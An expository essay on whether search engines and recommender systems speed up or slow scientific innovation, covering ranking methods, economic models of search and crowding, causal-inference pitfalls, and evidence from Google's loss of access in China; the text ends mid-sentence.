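# Do search engines and recommender systems speed up or slow innovation?

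## What would count as faster or slower innovation?

A search engine returns a ranked list of items in answer to a query. A recommender system suggests items without a query, using the similarity between items or the behaviour of its users. Google searches the open web, and Google Scholar searches academic literature. Recommender systems choose the next video on a streaming site and send scientists daily lists of new papers. Scientists and inventors can read only a small fraction of what exists, so the order of these lists strongly influences which earlier work they build on.

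Economists and researchers who study science disagree about whether search engines and recommender systems speed up or slow innovation. Quick access to relevant work should save time, but lists that send everyone to the same few papers could make research more uniform. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people measuring different things and calling them all "innovation."

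### How the lists get their order

The simplest way to rank documents is by their text. The system counts how often the query's words appear in each document and gives extra weight to rare words, so a query for "graphene membrane" favours documents that use both terms often. Newer systems also compare meanings. Google's public guide to its ranking systems describes software that relates words to concepts, so a page can rank well without containing the exact words of the query.

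Text alone does little to separate a good page from a bad one on the same subject. Google launched with PageRank, which addresses this by scoring a page on the links that point to it and giving more weight to links from pages with high scores. PageRank has changed a lot since, but Google still lists it among its core systems. In academic literature, citations serve the same purpose as links. According to Google Scholar, its ranking weighs a document's full text, place of publication, author, and how often and how recently other scholarly work has cited it.

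Google does not publish the weights, but outsiders can study the results. *Can we use Google Scholar to identify highly-cited documents?* (2016) examined 64,000 documents from 1950 to 2013, a thousand for each year. The correlation between a document's citations and its position number was −0.67, meaning that highly cited documents tended to appear nearer the top of the list. The query was deliberately generic, so text matching had little effect on the ranking, and a more specific query might well show a weaker correlation.

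Recommender systems work in two main ways. Content-based filtering suggests items similar to those a user liked, so a scientist who liked one paper on protein folding gets another. Collaborative filtering suggests items that people with similar tastes liked. If Ana and Ben have saved the same nine papers and Ana saves a tenth, the system suggests the tenth to Ben, whatever its subject.

Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues (2025), in *Scholar Inbox*, describe a content-based recommender that scientists use every day. It converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers with similar meaning get similar numbers. Users vote papers up or down, and the system fits a separate statistical model to each user's votes (78 positive ones on average), adding 5,000 random papers to represent work the user does not care about. The model scores every new paper from −100 to 100,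 and the daily list starts with the highest. New users have no votes yet (the "cold start problem"), so the system asks for their own publications or lets them pick papers from a map of science. Flicke and colleagues also note that no research recommender had yet become widely used, which probably explains why there is much more evidence on search engines in science than on recommenders.

*Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (Pinedo, Larrañaga and Arruarte, 2025) reviews 63 such systems from November 2021 to December 2024. About 54% start from a user or an author, and 30% from a single paper of interest. Three-quarters use data beyond the paper's own contents, and nearly four in five of those use citations. Citations therefore influence recommendations as well as search results, which makes popularity feedback possible, in which people use what a system shows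 them and the system shows it more as a result.

### Two activities called search

Kuhlmann's *Information Retrieval* (2021) uses the textbook definition of the field behind search engines: finding material, usually text documents, in a large collection to satisfy an information need. Under this definition, someone has already written down the answer.

Economists of innovation also use "search" for looking among possible solutions that nobody has tried. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) give the example of a chemist looking for a drug, who can include or leave out each of N molecular building blocks. There are 2^N possible compounds, or 1,024 for ten blocks and more than a billion for thirty. The chemist ranks the compounds by their predicted chance of success, tests the top one, and works down the list until a test succeeds or the next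 test isn't worth its cost. If a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $1 million, the chemist should stop once the chance of success drops below 1%. Better predictions move the compounds that work up the list, so the chemist succeeds more often and with fewer tests.

Search and prediction are easy to confuse because both involve a ranked list. A search engine can save a chemist from repeating a test that another laboratory published years ago, but only a predictive model can show which untested compound will bind to a protein. In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe research as a sequence that begins with a review of literature and data and continues through questions, ideas, designs and tests. Search engines directly help mostly with the review. The economists calculate the productivity of science by multiplying the four later stages together, so a weak stage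 lowers the total however good the others are. Faster reading therefore helps a laboratory little if its tests take two years.

### What innovation is, and how researchers count it

The OECD's *Concepts and definitions for measuring business innovation* (2018), a chapter of the international manual for innovation statistics, defines a business innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from the firm's previous ones and that the firm has put on the market or into use. By that definition, a scientific paper is not an innovation, nor is a patent on a device that nobody makes. Studies of search tools still mostly count papers and patents, because databases hold millions of them with dates, authors and references.

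Paper and patent counts are crude measures of innovation. A paper count gives a minor note the same weight as a major discovery, and authors can raise it by splitting one result across two articles. A patent count leaves out inventions that nobody thought worth patenting and the many that firms keep secret.

Citations show how much later work refers to a paper, but they arrive late. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, give the example of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which waited 34 years for recognition. Counting citations in its first decade would have missed its importance. Search engines may also influence which papers get cited. If Google Scholar tends to put highly cited papers at the top, citations partly reflect what it displayed, so they are a poor independent test of whether it improved science.

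Novelty scores measure how far a paper departs from existing knowledge. Zhao and Zhang describe an early one by Uzzi and colleagues, which takes every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and compares how often that pair occurs in the literature with how often chance would produce it. Papers with unusual pairs score as novel. Wang and colleagues look instead for pairs that no earlier paper had combined. When Bornmann and colleagues checked both scores against expert assessments, the first agreed with the experts and the second did not. Fontana and colleagues found that the first overlaps with interdisciplinarity, which is a different thing from newness. And both scores depend on reference lists, which a search engine can change directly: a scientist who finds a paper from a distant field in ten seconds may cite it without having had a different idea. (The disruption index, which records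 whether later work cites a paper alone or together with its sources, depends on reference lists too.)

Research productivity is new knowledge or growth per unit of research effort. Agrawal and colleagues write the production of knowledge as

Ȧ = ω · A · S

where Ȧ is the yearly addition to the stock of ideas, A the existing stock, S the number of scientists and ω their productivity. Dividing by A and then by S gives ω as the growth rate of knowledge per scientist. If a million scientists produce growth of 2% a year, and a generation later two million produce the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The weak spot is A, which nobody can observe. Economists often put economic output in its place, and output also depends on schooling, investment and wars.

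### Four outcomes

Volume is the number of papers, patents or products. Quality is how much each one is worth to others. Breadth is the range of topics a field covers, and growth is the rate at which knowledge or economic output increases. A tool can raise one of these while lowering another. If a field published 100 papers a year on 20 topics before a new tool arrived and 130 a year on 12 topics afterward, volume would have risen by 30% and breadth fallen by 40%. Both "the tool speeds up science" and "the tool narrows science" would be correct.

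Breadth of reading should be measured across a group of scientists, because each may read more widely than before while they all end up reading the same things. A study of individual reading lists can miss this narrowing of the field.

The average quality of inventions can rise while the variation in their quality falls. Fleming (2001) found in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* that inventors who experiment with unfamiliar components and combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but with more variable results. A tool that steers inventors towards familiar components and combinations could therefore raise the average quality of patents but prevent a few of the best ones.

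### A higher level or a higher rate of growth

Growth is the hardest of the four to establish, because a one-time rise in output looks much like faster growth for years. Suppose a field makes 1,000 discoveries a year, and that number grows by 2% annually. One tool raises output by 10% once and leaves the growth rate at 2%. Another causes no immediate jump but raises the growth rate to 3%.

| Discoveries in | No new tool | One-off 10% rise | Growth of 3% |
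|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,020 | 1,122 | 1,030 |
| Year 10 | 1,219 | 1,341 | 1,344 |
| Year 50 | 2,692 | 2,961 | 4,384 |

In year 1 the first tool looks far better. By year 10 the two are even, and by year 50 the second is almost 50% ahead. Most studies of search tools follow their subjects for only a few years, so they estimate a change in level.

Theories differ on whether better tools can permanently raise growth. In the formula above, a lasting 10% rise in ω raises growth from 2% to 2.2% indefinitely. If each discovery makes the next one harder, the same rise speeds up growth only temporarily, though the level stays higher than it would have been.

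The difference between the two kinds of gain matters in current arguments about AI. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add at most 0.55% to total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) over ten years. Acemoglu left out changes to the process of science because he thought large ones were unlikely within the decade. Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of the growth rate from 2% to 4% transformational. After ten years, an economy growing at 4% would be about 21% larger than if it had grown at 2%.

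### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

People choose their tools. Scientists who sign up for a paper recommender may be more ambitious than their colleagues, or work in a busier field, and would have published more without it. This is selection bias, and it spoils any plain comparison of users with non-users. Suppose the yearly number of papers per scientist looks like this:

| | Before the tool | After | Change |
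|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Non-adopters | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group over the same period. Here, the adopters' output rose by two papers a year and the other group's by one, so the estimated effect of the tool is one extra paper a year. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give an effect of three papers a year, because it would include the two-paper lead the adopters already had.

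That answer is right only if the adopters would have gained one paper without the tool, as everyone else did. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this assumption parallel trends, and they stress that nothing guarantees it when people choose whether to adopt. Lasting differences between the groups cancel out, but the assumption can fail when the choice follows recent events, as when a scientist signs up because she has just won a large grant. The result also depends on the units. Both groups in the table grew by exactly 50%, so in percentages the effect of the tool is zero. Baker and colleagues point out that trends can be parallel in one form of the data and not in another.

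Baker and colleagues' main example is the expansion of Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, which some states adopted in 2014 and others did not. Among adults aged 20 to 64, the average county in the expanding states had about 55 fewer deaths per 100,000 that year than the average county elsewhere, but the gap was about the same in 2013. Death rates rose by 9.3 in the first group and 9.1 in the second, so the estimated effect is a rise of 0.1 (the rates are rounded). Weighting counties by population changes the estimate to a fall of 2.6 deaths, with a standard error of 1.5. The unweighted estimate describes the average county, and the weighted one describes the average adult. Studies of research tools face a similar choice between the average scientist and the average paper.

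When groups adopt at different dates, as universities do with a new database, the traditional regression method can give some effects negative weight. In principle, its estimate can then show harm even when every true effect is a benefit. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers to see how often this matters. Estimates from the traditional method and two newer ones had opposite signs in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, but much of that was noise. Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. Older studies of staggered adoption are therefore worth rechecking, but most of their conclusions should hold.

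For search engines, the more problematic assumption is that the tool has no effect on people who do not use it. If users of a search engine all begin to cite the same papers, those papers gain standing among non-users too. Both groups then shift together, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes that shift from the estimate. A randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets the tool, removes selection bias but misses the same effect unless the lottery assigns whole fields or communities at once.

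## How could better search raise or lower the rate of discovery?

A scientist who cannot find an earlier result has to do without it or produce it again. Search engines reduce the time and effort needed to find relevant existing knowledge. Most arguments that they speed up discovery start from this saving, while most arguments that they slow it down start from the effects of many people saving effort with the same tool.

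### Reaching more of what is known

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, express the first argument as a formula. If the existing stock of knowledge contains A items, one researcher can reach A^φ of them, including those she already knows and those she could find if she needed them. The exponent φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1, and the economists expect search tools to raise it. Their examples are Google, Meta, a service for finding relevant scientific papers, and BenchSci, which searches millions of papers for reports on which compounds worked in experiments.

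New ideas come from combining old ones. The count works as it did for the chemist's building blocks, so the researcher has 2^(A^φ) combinations to try. Most are worthless, and other people have already found many of the useful ones. Her discoveries in a given period are

β · ((2^(A^φ))^θ − 1) / θ

where β is a scaling constant and θ (theta), between 0 and 1, governs how readily combinations turn into discoveries. At θ = 1, discoveries rise in step with the number of combinations. As θ approaches 0, the formula shrinks to β · ln(2) · A^φ, and discoveries rise only in step with the number of items within reach. That limiting case is the standard equation of modern growth theory, which economists associate with Paul Romer and Charles Jones.

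Take a stock of 1,000,000 items. At φ = 0.50 the researcher reaches 1,000 of them, and at φ = 0.55 about 1,995. A small change in the exponent nearly doubles her reach. With β set to 1, her discoveries are:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.50 | 693 | 1,000 | 102,300 |
| φ = 0.55 | 1,383 | 2,987 | about 101 million |

In the model, the same improvement in search doubles discoveries, triples them or multiplies them almost a thousandfold, depending on a parameter that is very hard to measure. The last column is absurd as a forecast. The model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

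Moving to the right in the table is a different kind of progress, and it comes from tools that predict which untested combinations will work, like the chemist's ranked list of compounds. These tools change θ but not φ. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might work as drugs. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to where AI enters the formula.

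In theory, wider reach can also raise growth permanently. In the θ = 0 case, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 1%/(1 − φ) a year, which is 2% at φ = 0.50 and 2.2% at φ = 0.55. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth fades to zero at either value of φ, and better search raises the number of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. Growth fades partly because each researcher can reach a shrinking share of the stock (the "burden of knowledge"). At φ = 0.50, a researcher can reach 1,000 items in a stock of one million, or 0.1%, and 2,000 in a stock of four million, or 0.05%.

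These effects are for a single researcher, and a field's output is the sum of its researchers' output only if they make different discoveries. Jones's growth model accounts for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power below one, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles output. If a search engine leads everyone to the same 1,995 items, that power falls, and the field may lose some or all of what each researcher gained.

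### How a small lead grows

Scientists used popularity as a filter long before Google. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little. He named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given."

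Merton thought the effect also shaped what people read. He cites an estimate that a chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. With so many articles to choose from, readers look for cues, and the author's reputation is a convenient one. In a survey by the American Psychological Association, psychologists based 15% to 23% of their choices of article on it.

A search engine that ranks papers by citations automatically steers readers toward papers that are already cited. Suppose two papers are equally good, but one has 11 citations and the other 10, and the engine puts the first on top. If the top paper gets seven of every ten new citations, then after 100 more the count is 81 to 40. If the engine instead shuffled the two at random for each reader, the count would be about 61 to 60. Because of this popularity feedback, readers can learn almost nothing from the final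 count about which paper is better.

Merton thought that giving more attention to well-known scientists had both good and bad effects. It is unfair to unknown scientists, but important work by a known author spreads faster, and readers who pay close attention to it may learn more. It does damage when reputation replaces judgement of the work itself. Merton's example is a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science without his name on it. The committee turned it down as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

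*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) cites a model in which unequal credit of this kind can help spread scientists efficiently across problems. So popularity feedback harms discovery only when the early lead comes from luck and the overlooked work is worth more than the time the shortcut saves.

### When everyone uses the same list

A ranking can do harm even if it involves no feedback and is more accurate than anyone's own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

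If two firms use the same algorithm to rank job candidates, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's next choice, which is subject to the same mistakes. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would add an independent judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill, which might do better to rank the remaining candidates again the next day than to hire its original second choice.

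Their theorem is that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, although both would be better off if neither had it. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still better on average than the second name on that list. The second is that the firm that chooses second does better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately.

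The same logic works for two laboratories choosing among three projects worth 10, 5 and 0. Suppose each laboratory's own ranking puts the best project first 57% of the time and a shared tool does so 60% of the time. (The errors follow a standard statistical model, the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order.) The expected value of a laboratory's project is then:

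| | Other laboratory uses its own judgement | Other laboratory uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Shared tool | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Whatever the other laboratory does, the tool pays. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up with 6.18 when they could have had 6.21.

That is a loss of less than half of 1%, and it disappears if the tool is good enough. With a tool that puts the best project first 64% of the time, both laboratories would get 6.35. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk, though it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture. On this evidence, shared errors alone are a weak reason to expect a slow-down.

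When one firm hires a candidate, other firms must turn to their next choice, but a laboratory can work on a project that another laboratory has already chosen.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a model in which a group chooses among projects of unknown value over two periods. Everyone sees the results of the first period before choosing again. Several people can choose the same project, and each receives its full value. Suppose there are five projects, each with a 60% chance of being worth nothing, a 30% chance of being worth 30 and a 10% chance of being worth 100. With no prior information, the group spreads out in the first period, has a 41% chance of finding a project worth 100, and earns about 75 per person over the two periods.

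Suppose everyone now learns, correctly, that one project is worth 30. An unknown project is worth only 19 on average, and the 10% chance of finding something better for the second period doesn't make up the difference. Each person ignores the value of their own exploration to the others, so everyone chooses the known project in both periods and gets 60, and nobody finds the best project. If the revealed project had been worth 100, everyone would have gained, and if it had been worth nothing, they would have explored the rest much as before.

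In an online experiment with this structure, revealing a middling project cut group payoffs by 5% and the chance of finding the best outcome by 56%. Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked at research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases between 1980 and 2019. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if the early candidates had all been poor. The average delay was 2.8 years. The two groups of diseases might have differed in other ways, so the economists also used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and tend to be studied first. Whether those genes are promising for a given disease is close to chance, and this method confirmed the result.

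The study shows how accurate information about a decent option can affect a group. None of these people were using a search engine, but a search engine or recommender that showed everyone the same decent option would plausibly have the same effect, faster.

Hoelzemann and colleagues find the effect weaker in disease areas with more competition, and Bergstrom and colleagues' model gives one reason. In their example, three experts on ancient languages consider racing to decode an inscription. Alice has "scientific capital" of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4, and their chances of winning are proportional to it. The prize is worth 20. The racers together lose 5 from neglecting other work, shared in the same proportions, and each gives up another 4 to get started. If only Alice and Bob race, they expect to gain 6 and 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.8 by joining them, so she works on something else.

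Better search could bring Carol back into the race, because the entry cost includes the time needed to master new techniques. If that cost falls from 4 to 3, she expects to gain a little by joining. The expected time to a solution then falls by about a fifth, but the racers' joint gain is 6, compared with 9 if only Alice and Bob had raced. Whether society benefits overall depends on how much it values an earlier answer and what Carol would have done otherwise.

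### Chance meetings and lost hours

The arguments so far concern deliberate search, but scientists also come across useful ideas by accident, in the next article in a printed journal or in conversation with a neighbour from another department.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, model what happens to such contacts when distance stops mattering. Each person can keep up with only a limited number of others. When distance limits communication, those others are a mix of whoever lives nearby. When it doesn't, people who prefer their own type can fill all their places with them. In one example, twelve people of three types start in small mixed local groups, then regroup by type across the whole network. The average similarity of what any two of them know falls from 0.77 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also imagine a butcher,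 a brewer and a baker who each join a worldwide community of their own trade. The meat, drink and bread all improve, but nobody can combine them into a balanced meal.

The result depends on what people prefer. If they prefer variety, the same technology mixes them more than geography did. The published version of *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 2005) includes both possibilities, more mixing and less.

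Scientists' search and recommendation tools probably favour ideas similar to those their users already know, whatever the users want. People write queries in familiar words, which favours local search (looking for ideas close to familiar ones) over distant search in unfamiliar fields. Content-based recommenders also favour similar material, but collaborative filtering can recommend work on unrelated subjects.

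Search tools can also slow discovery in a simpler way, by distracting scientists. If a search engine saves a scientist three hours a week but the alerts, feeds and recommended articles that come with it take up four, she has an hour less for research. In the growth formula, this looks like a fall in the number of scientists. The lost time is hard to observe because reading a recommended paper may be work or a way of avoiding it. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson mention a Peruvian psychologist who complained that he had become obsessed with the internet and spent all his free time there, though much of what he did online was read psychology.

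### The reward for making something new

Recommendations also affect how much a firm earns from an invention. Suppose a hundred companies could each develop a new app for $1 million, and customers will spend $150 million on apps. If the new apps share that money evenly, each earns $1.5 million and all hundred are worth developing. If an app store's recommendations steer 80% of the spending to established apps, the new apps share the remaining $30 million, which covers the cost of developing only thirty of them.

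Concentration does less damage when newcomers can win. If the 80% goes to ten of the hundred new apps and nobody knows in advance which ten, a new app's expected earnings are still $1.5 million. Only companies that cannot afford the risk drop out. Recommendations can also raise the return on inventing if they help the few people who want an obscure product find it.

### A hundred researchers and twenty problems

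One calculation can show both the gain to each researcher and the loss from crowding. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 20 lines of inquiry, and each researcher has a 0.1 chance of solving the line she works on. With five people on each line, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, so the field solves about 8.2 lines.

A new search tool doubles everyone's chance to 0.2. It also gives everyone the same list, and they crowd onto fewer lines:

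| Lines worked on | Chance per researcher | Lines solved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 (no tool) | 8.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

With about nine lines of research, the field solves as many problems as it did before the tool existed. With fewer, it solves less, even though every researcher has become twice as good. With four lines, no tool could help much, because the field can solve at most four problems however good its researchers are. The twenty-fifth person on a line adds about 0.001 to the chance of solving it. Merton raised the general question in 1968, asking how much redundant effort on a problem is worthwhile before more effort adds almost nothing.

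The calculation unrealistically assumes that all lines are equally valuable and that attempts are independent. If the tool picks better lines, crowding may produce more value, but the four chosen lines must be worth slightly more than twice the average of all twenty. The tool also helps if it can identify dead ends. If only four of the lines are solvable and the tool finds them, the field solves 4.0 with the tool and 1.6 without it.

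Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. Five people who read the same papers may all try the same approach. In the extreme case they succeed or fail together, so each line of research effectively gets one attempt. The field then solves an average of 2 lines without the tool and 0.8 with it, when researchers work on only four lines.

The loss is temporary if researchers abandon solved lines and move to new ones each year. After three years, the crowded field has solved about 12 of the twenty lines, and the field without the tool about 19. Both eventually solve all twenty, so here crowding delays discovery without preventing it. But a line that everyone forgets may never be solved.

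### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms should leave different traces in the data, which makes it possible to test them separately.

| Mechanism | What should be visible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wider reach (higher φ) | People who previously had poor access gain most, and output falls if they lose the tool | Equal gains for those who already had good access |
| Better prediction (higher θ) | Fewer failed tests for each success | More papers with the same failure rate |
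| Popularity feedback | Equally good items drift apart after chance puts one of them higher | The gap closes as readers learn more |
| Shared ranking | Users' choices grow more alike as more people adopt the tool | Users vary as much as non-users |
| A good-enough option on display | Fewer new options tried after a middling find, but not after a failure | The same drop after any find |
| Fewer chance meetings | More contact within specialties and less between them | Contact between specialties rises too |
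| Distraction | More hours on the tool, fewer on experiments and writing | Research hours hold steady |
| Concentrated demand | Fewer new products and entrants, with sales moving to the leaders | Entry holds up as sales concentrate |

Some patterns fit several rows of the table. For example, citations would concentrate on fewer papers under popularity feedback, under a shared ranking, or if a search engine got better at finding the best work. To tell these causes apart, a study needs a case in which something unrelated to quality determines which papers people see.

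## What happened to research and invention in China when Google became unavailable?

If search engines speed up discovery by widening what each researcher can reach, people who lose a good one should produce less. China offers a test of this because Google had about 40% of the search market in mainland China at the end of 2009, and from June 2014 most people there could not open it. Three studies compare Chinese firms, inventors or economists with others who lost less access, and all three find that the loss did harm. The studies differ on when the loss of access began, which affects how reliable each estimate is.

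### From withdrawal to full block

Google entered mainland China in 2006 and, like every search engine there, had to censor its results. Its main competitor was the Chinese company Baidu. Hussinger and Palladini's *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (2024) cites market data in which Baidu had 58% of searches at the end of 2009 and Google had 40%.

In January 2010 Google announced that it and more than twenty other American companies had suffered a cyberattack from China, and that outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results on March 22. According to its *A new approach to China* (2010), Google would now redirect visitors from its mainland site, Google.cn, to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland.

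The search engine remained available after that point, apart from brief disruptions. On March 30 mainland users lost access to the Hong Kong site, and Google blamed China's internet filtering system (the "Great Firewall"). Guynn (2010), in *Google now blames China for search engine outage*, reported that traffic was already back to normal. At the end of June Google gave up the automatic redirect to keep its Chinese licence, as PBS's *Google Stops Redirect for Chinese Users* (2010) reported, and visitors had to click through to the Hong Kong site. The authorities renewed the licence in July. When Google's monitoring page showed a complete blockage later that month, Liedtke (2010), in *False alarm*, found that the page had overstated a small disruption and that the search engine still worked.

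Over the next two years the service became unreliable. Google's *Better search in mainland China* (2012) describes searches that ended in an error message, after which users typically could not reach Google for a minute or more. Engineers reviewed the 350,000 most popular queries in China and found that many of the triggers were everyday characters. One was 江, a common surname that also means "river," so a search for the Yangtze River could break the connection. Google's share of the Chinese search market was down to 1.2% by April 2014, according to AFP's *China blocks Google sites ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* (2014).

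China fully blocked Google around June 1, 2014, days before the 25th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. GreatFire's *Google disrupted prior to Tiananmen Anniversary* found that the block covered search, images, translation and Gmail, along with every country's version of the site. Benton's *China Escalating Attack on Google*, a digest of press coverage, reported that the block affected about nine in ten Chinese users, and Google's traffic from China fell by half.

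### What Baidu missed

People in China could still use Baidu, so the studies measure the effect of having Baidu instead of Google, which is smaller than the effect of having no search engine. Baidu was weak on foreign material. Hussinger and Palladini note that it ranked Chinese-language pages above foreign ones and mixed advertisements into its results. In a national survey, 44% of respondents complained of "garbage information" and bad links.

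In the online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022) searched Google and Baidu for an American patent by its number, US7396142. Google returned pages about the patent. Baidu returned a parcel tracking number one time and a currency conversion another time.

Hussinger and Palladini cite a survey of almost 800 Chinese scientists that the journal *Nature* ran just before Google withdrew from China. More than 80% used Google's search engine to find academic papers, and close to 60% used it to learn about discoveries or other scientists' research programmes. After Google left, visits to the publisher Wiley's online library through Google fell by around 30%, and visits through Google Scholar fell by around 15%.

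### Which year was the shock?

Google's withdrawal from China is useful for studying how search affects innovation because Google left over a dispute about hacking and censorship, which had nothing to do with research. Good and bad scientists alike lost access, which avoids the selection bias that arises when people choose their own tools. A difference-in-differences study still needs a comparison group and a date that separates the periods before and after the withdrawal.

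Kong and colleagues date the loss of Google to 2010, as do Hussinger and Palladini. So do Wang, Yu and Zhang (2018) in *Panda Games*, a study of company announcements. Hussinger and Palladini argue that the search engine was the essential service for scientists, because Google Scholar was still underdeveloped. They quote Kong and colleagues' account, in which China blocked the Hong Kong site on March 30, 2010, and Google became "excessively difficult" to use from the mainland after June 30. Press reports from 2010 contradict much of that account, since the March outage ended within a day and the search engine was working at the end of July.

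Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, treat Google as unavailable from June 1, 2014, when it was blocked. In their view, Google only became less popular after 2010, because it had lost Google.cn and did little to promote itself, and the block was the "fatal blow". The block was sudden and nearly complete, but its weakness as an experiment is that few people in China were still using Google by then.

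Access to Google got worse in steps, so measuring the effect from a single date can mislead. Suppose a group's output was 100 before 2010, 90 from 2010 to 2013 and 80 after the block, while the comparison group's output never changed. Comparing the years after the block with the four years before it would show a fall of 11%, although the total loss is 20%. Dating the shock to 2010 would average the mild and severe stages together.

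### Firms that relied on foreign patents

Kong and colleagues compare Chinese firms whose patents had cited foreign patents before Google left, which they count as affected, with other Chinese firms. A national policy that changed innovation equally in all Chinese firms would therefore not change the difference between the two groups.

They find a persistent fall in both the amount and the quality of innovation among the affected firms. As a check, they repeated the analysis with 2012 as the date of the shock, when interruptions were common. The estimates adjust for each firm's size, age, research spending and other finances, and for anything that affected a whole industry or province in a given year. Converted from logarithms into percentages, the changes relative to the comparison firms are:

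| Outcome per firm and year | Change |
|---|---|
| Patents | −29% |
| Explorative patents (those that move into knowledge new to the firm) | −22% |
| Citations received | −38% |
| Citations per patent | −14% |

Kong and colleagues add one to each patent count before taking logarithms, so that firms with no patents can stay in the data. The estimated percentage drop therefore applies to the count plus one, and a firm that would have filed nine patents files about six.

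The losses were larger in industries where foreign technology dominates, in regions with additional local web filters, and among firms with few other sources of foreign information. The affected firms also cited fewer foreign patents. All of this fits a loss of access to foreign knowledge.

The way the study picks affected firms is a weak point. A firm can cite a foreign patent only by filing a patent of its own, so every affected firm had already been inventing. Some would have been in an unusually productive period and would have returned to normal even if Google had stayed available, while firms with no patents could not decline. Adjusting for each firm's average does not remove this problem. But a return to normal does not explain why the fall was bigger in regions with local filters, so it probably explains only part of the result.

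Losing Google also changed firms' behavior in ways that had little to do with inventors. Wang, Yu and Zhang found that Chinese firms' announcements about their foreign transactions became more bullish after 2010 than their announcements about domestic ones, presumably because investors could no longer easily check the foreign ones. If investors knew less about firms with foreign business, the money available for research might have changed too. Kong and colleagues' results for independent inventors help with this problem, because independent inventors have no shareholders. Among those who had cited foreign patents, the chance of filing a successful patent in a given year fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to other independent inventors, and the chance of filing an explorative one fell by 8.5 points. The objection about productive spells also applies to individuals, perhaps more strongly,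 since many may patent only once or twice.

### Inventors and unfamiliar fields

Zheng and Wang look at patents that inventors in China filed in the United States before and after the 2014 block. They compare these inventors with those in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, matching inventions on characteristics such as technology.

After the block, inventors in China searched closer to what they already knew, both technologically and cognitively. Zheng and Wang also estimate that the economic value of inventions from China fell by around 8%, or $57,000, relative to those from the neighbouring economies. Inventors with larger networks of collaborators lost less, which suggests that colleagues can partly replace a search engine. The loss was greater in technologies close to science, where inventors have more to gain from reading academic work.

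Inventors in China explored unfamiliar ideas less when Google was unavailable. This is evidence against the argument that search tools narrow research because people write queries in familiar words and so find familiar ideas. Google may still have had that bias, but inventors explored more with it than with only Baidu, their colleagues and the scientific databases. The evidence doesn't show how Google compares with a system designed to encourage variety.

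Google's 1.2% market share just before the block makes the size of the effect harder to believe. If only 1.2% of Chinese inventors had relied on Google, the average value of inventions could not have fallen by 8%, even if those inventors had produced nothing of value afterwards. If losing Google cut the value of a user's inventions by a fifth, two in five inventors must still have been using it to account for the 8% fall. This is possible, because people who file American patents need foreign information far more than the average web user does, and the *Nature* survey shows how popular Google was among scientists in 2010. But inventors would have to have been very different from everyone else. Another change around 2014 that affected Chinese inventors but not their neighbours could also explain part of the fall, though it would have to have affected inventors with few collaborators more than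 others.

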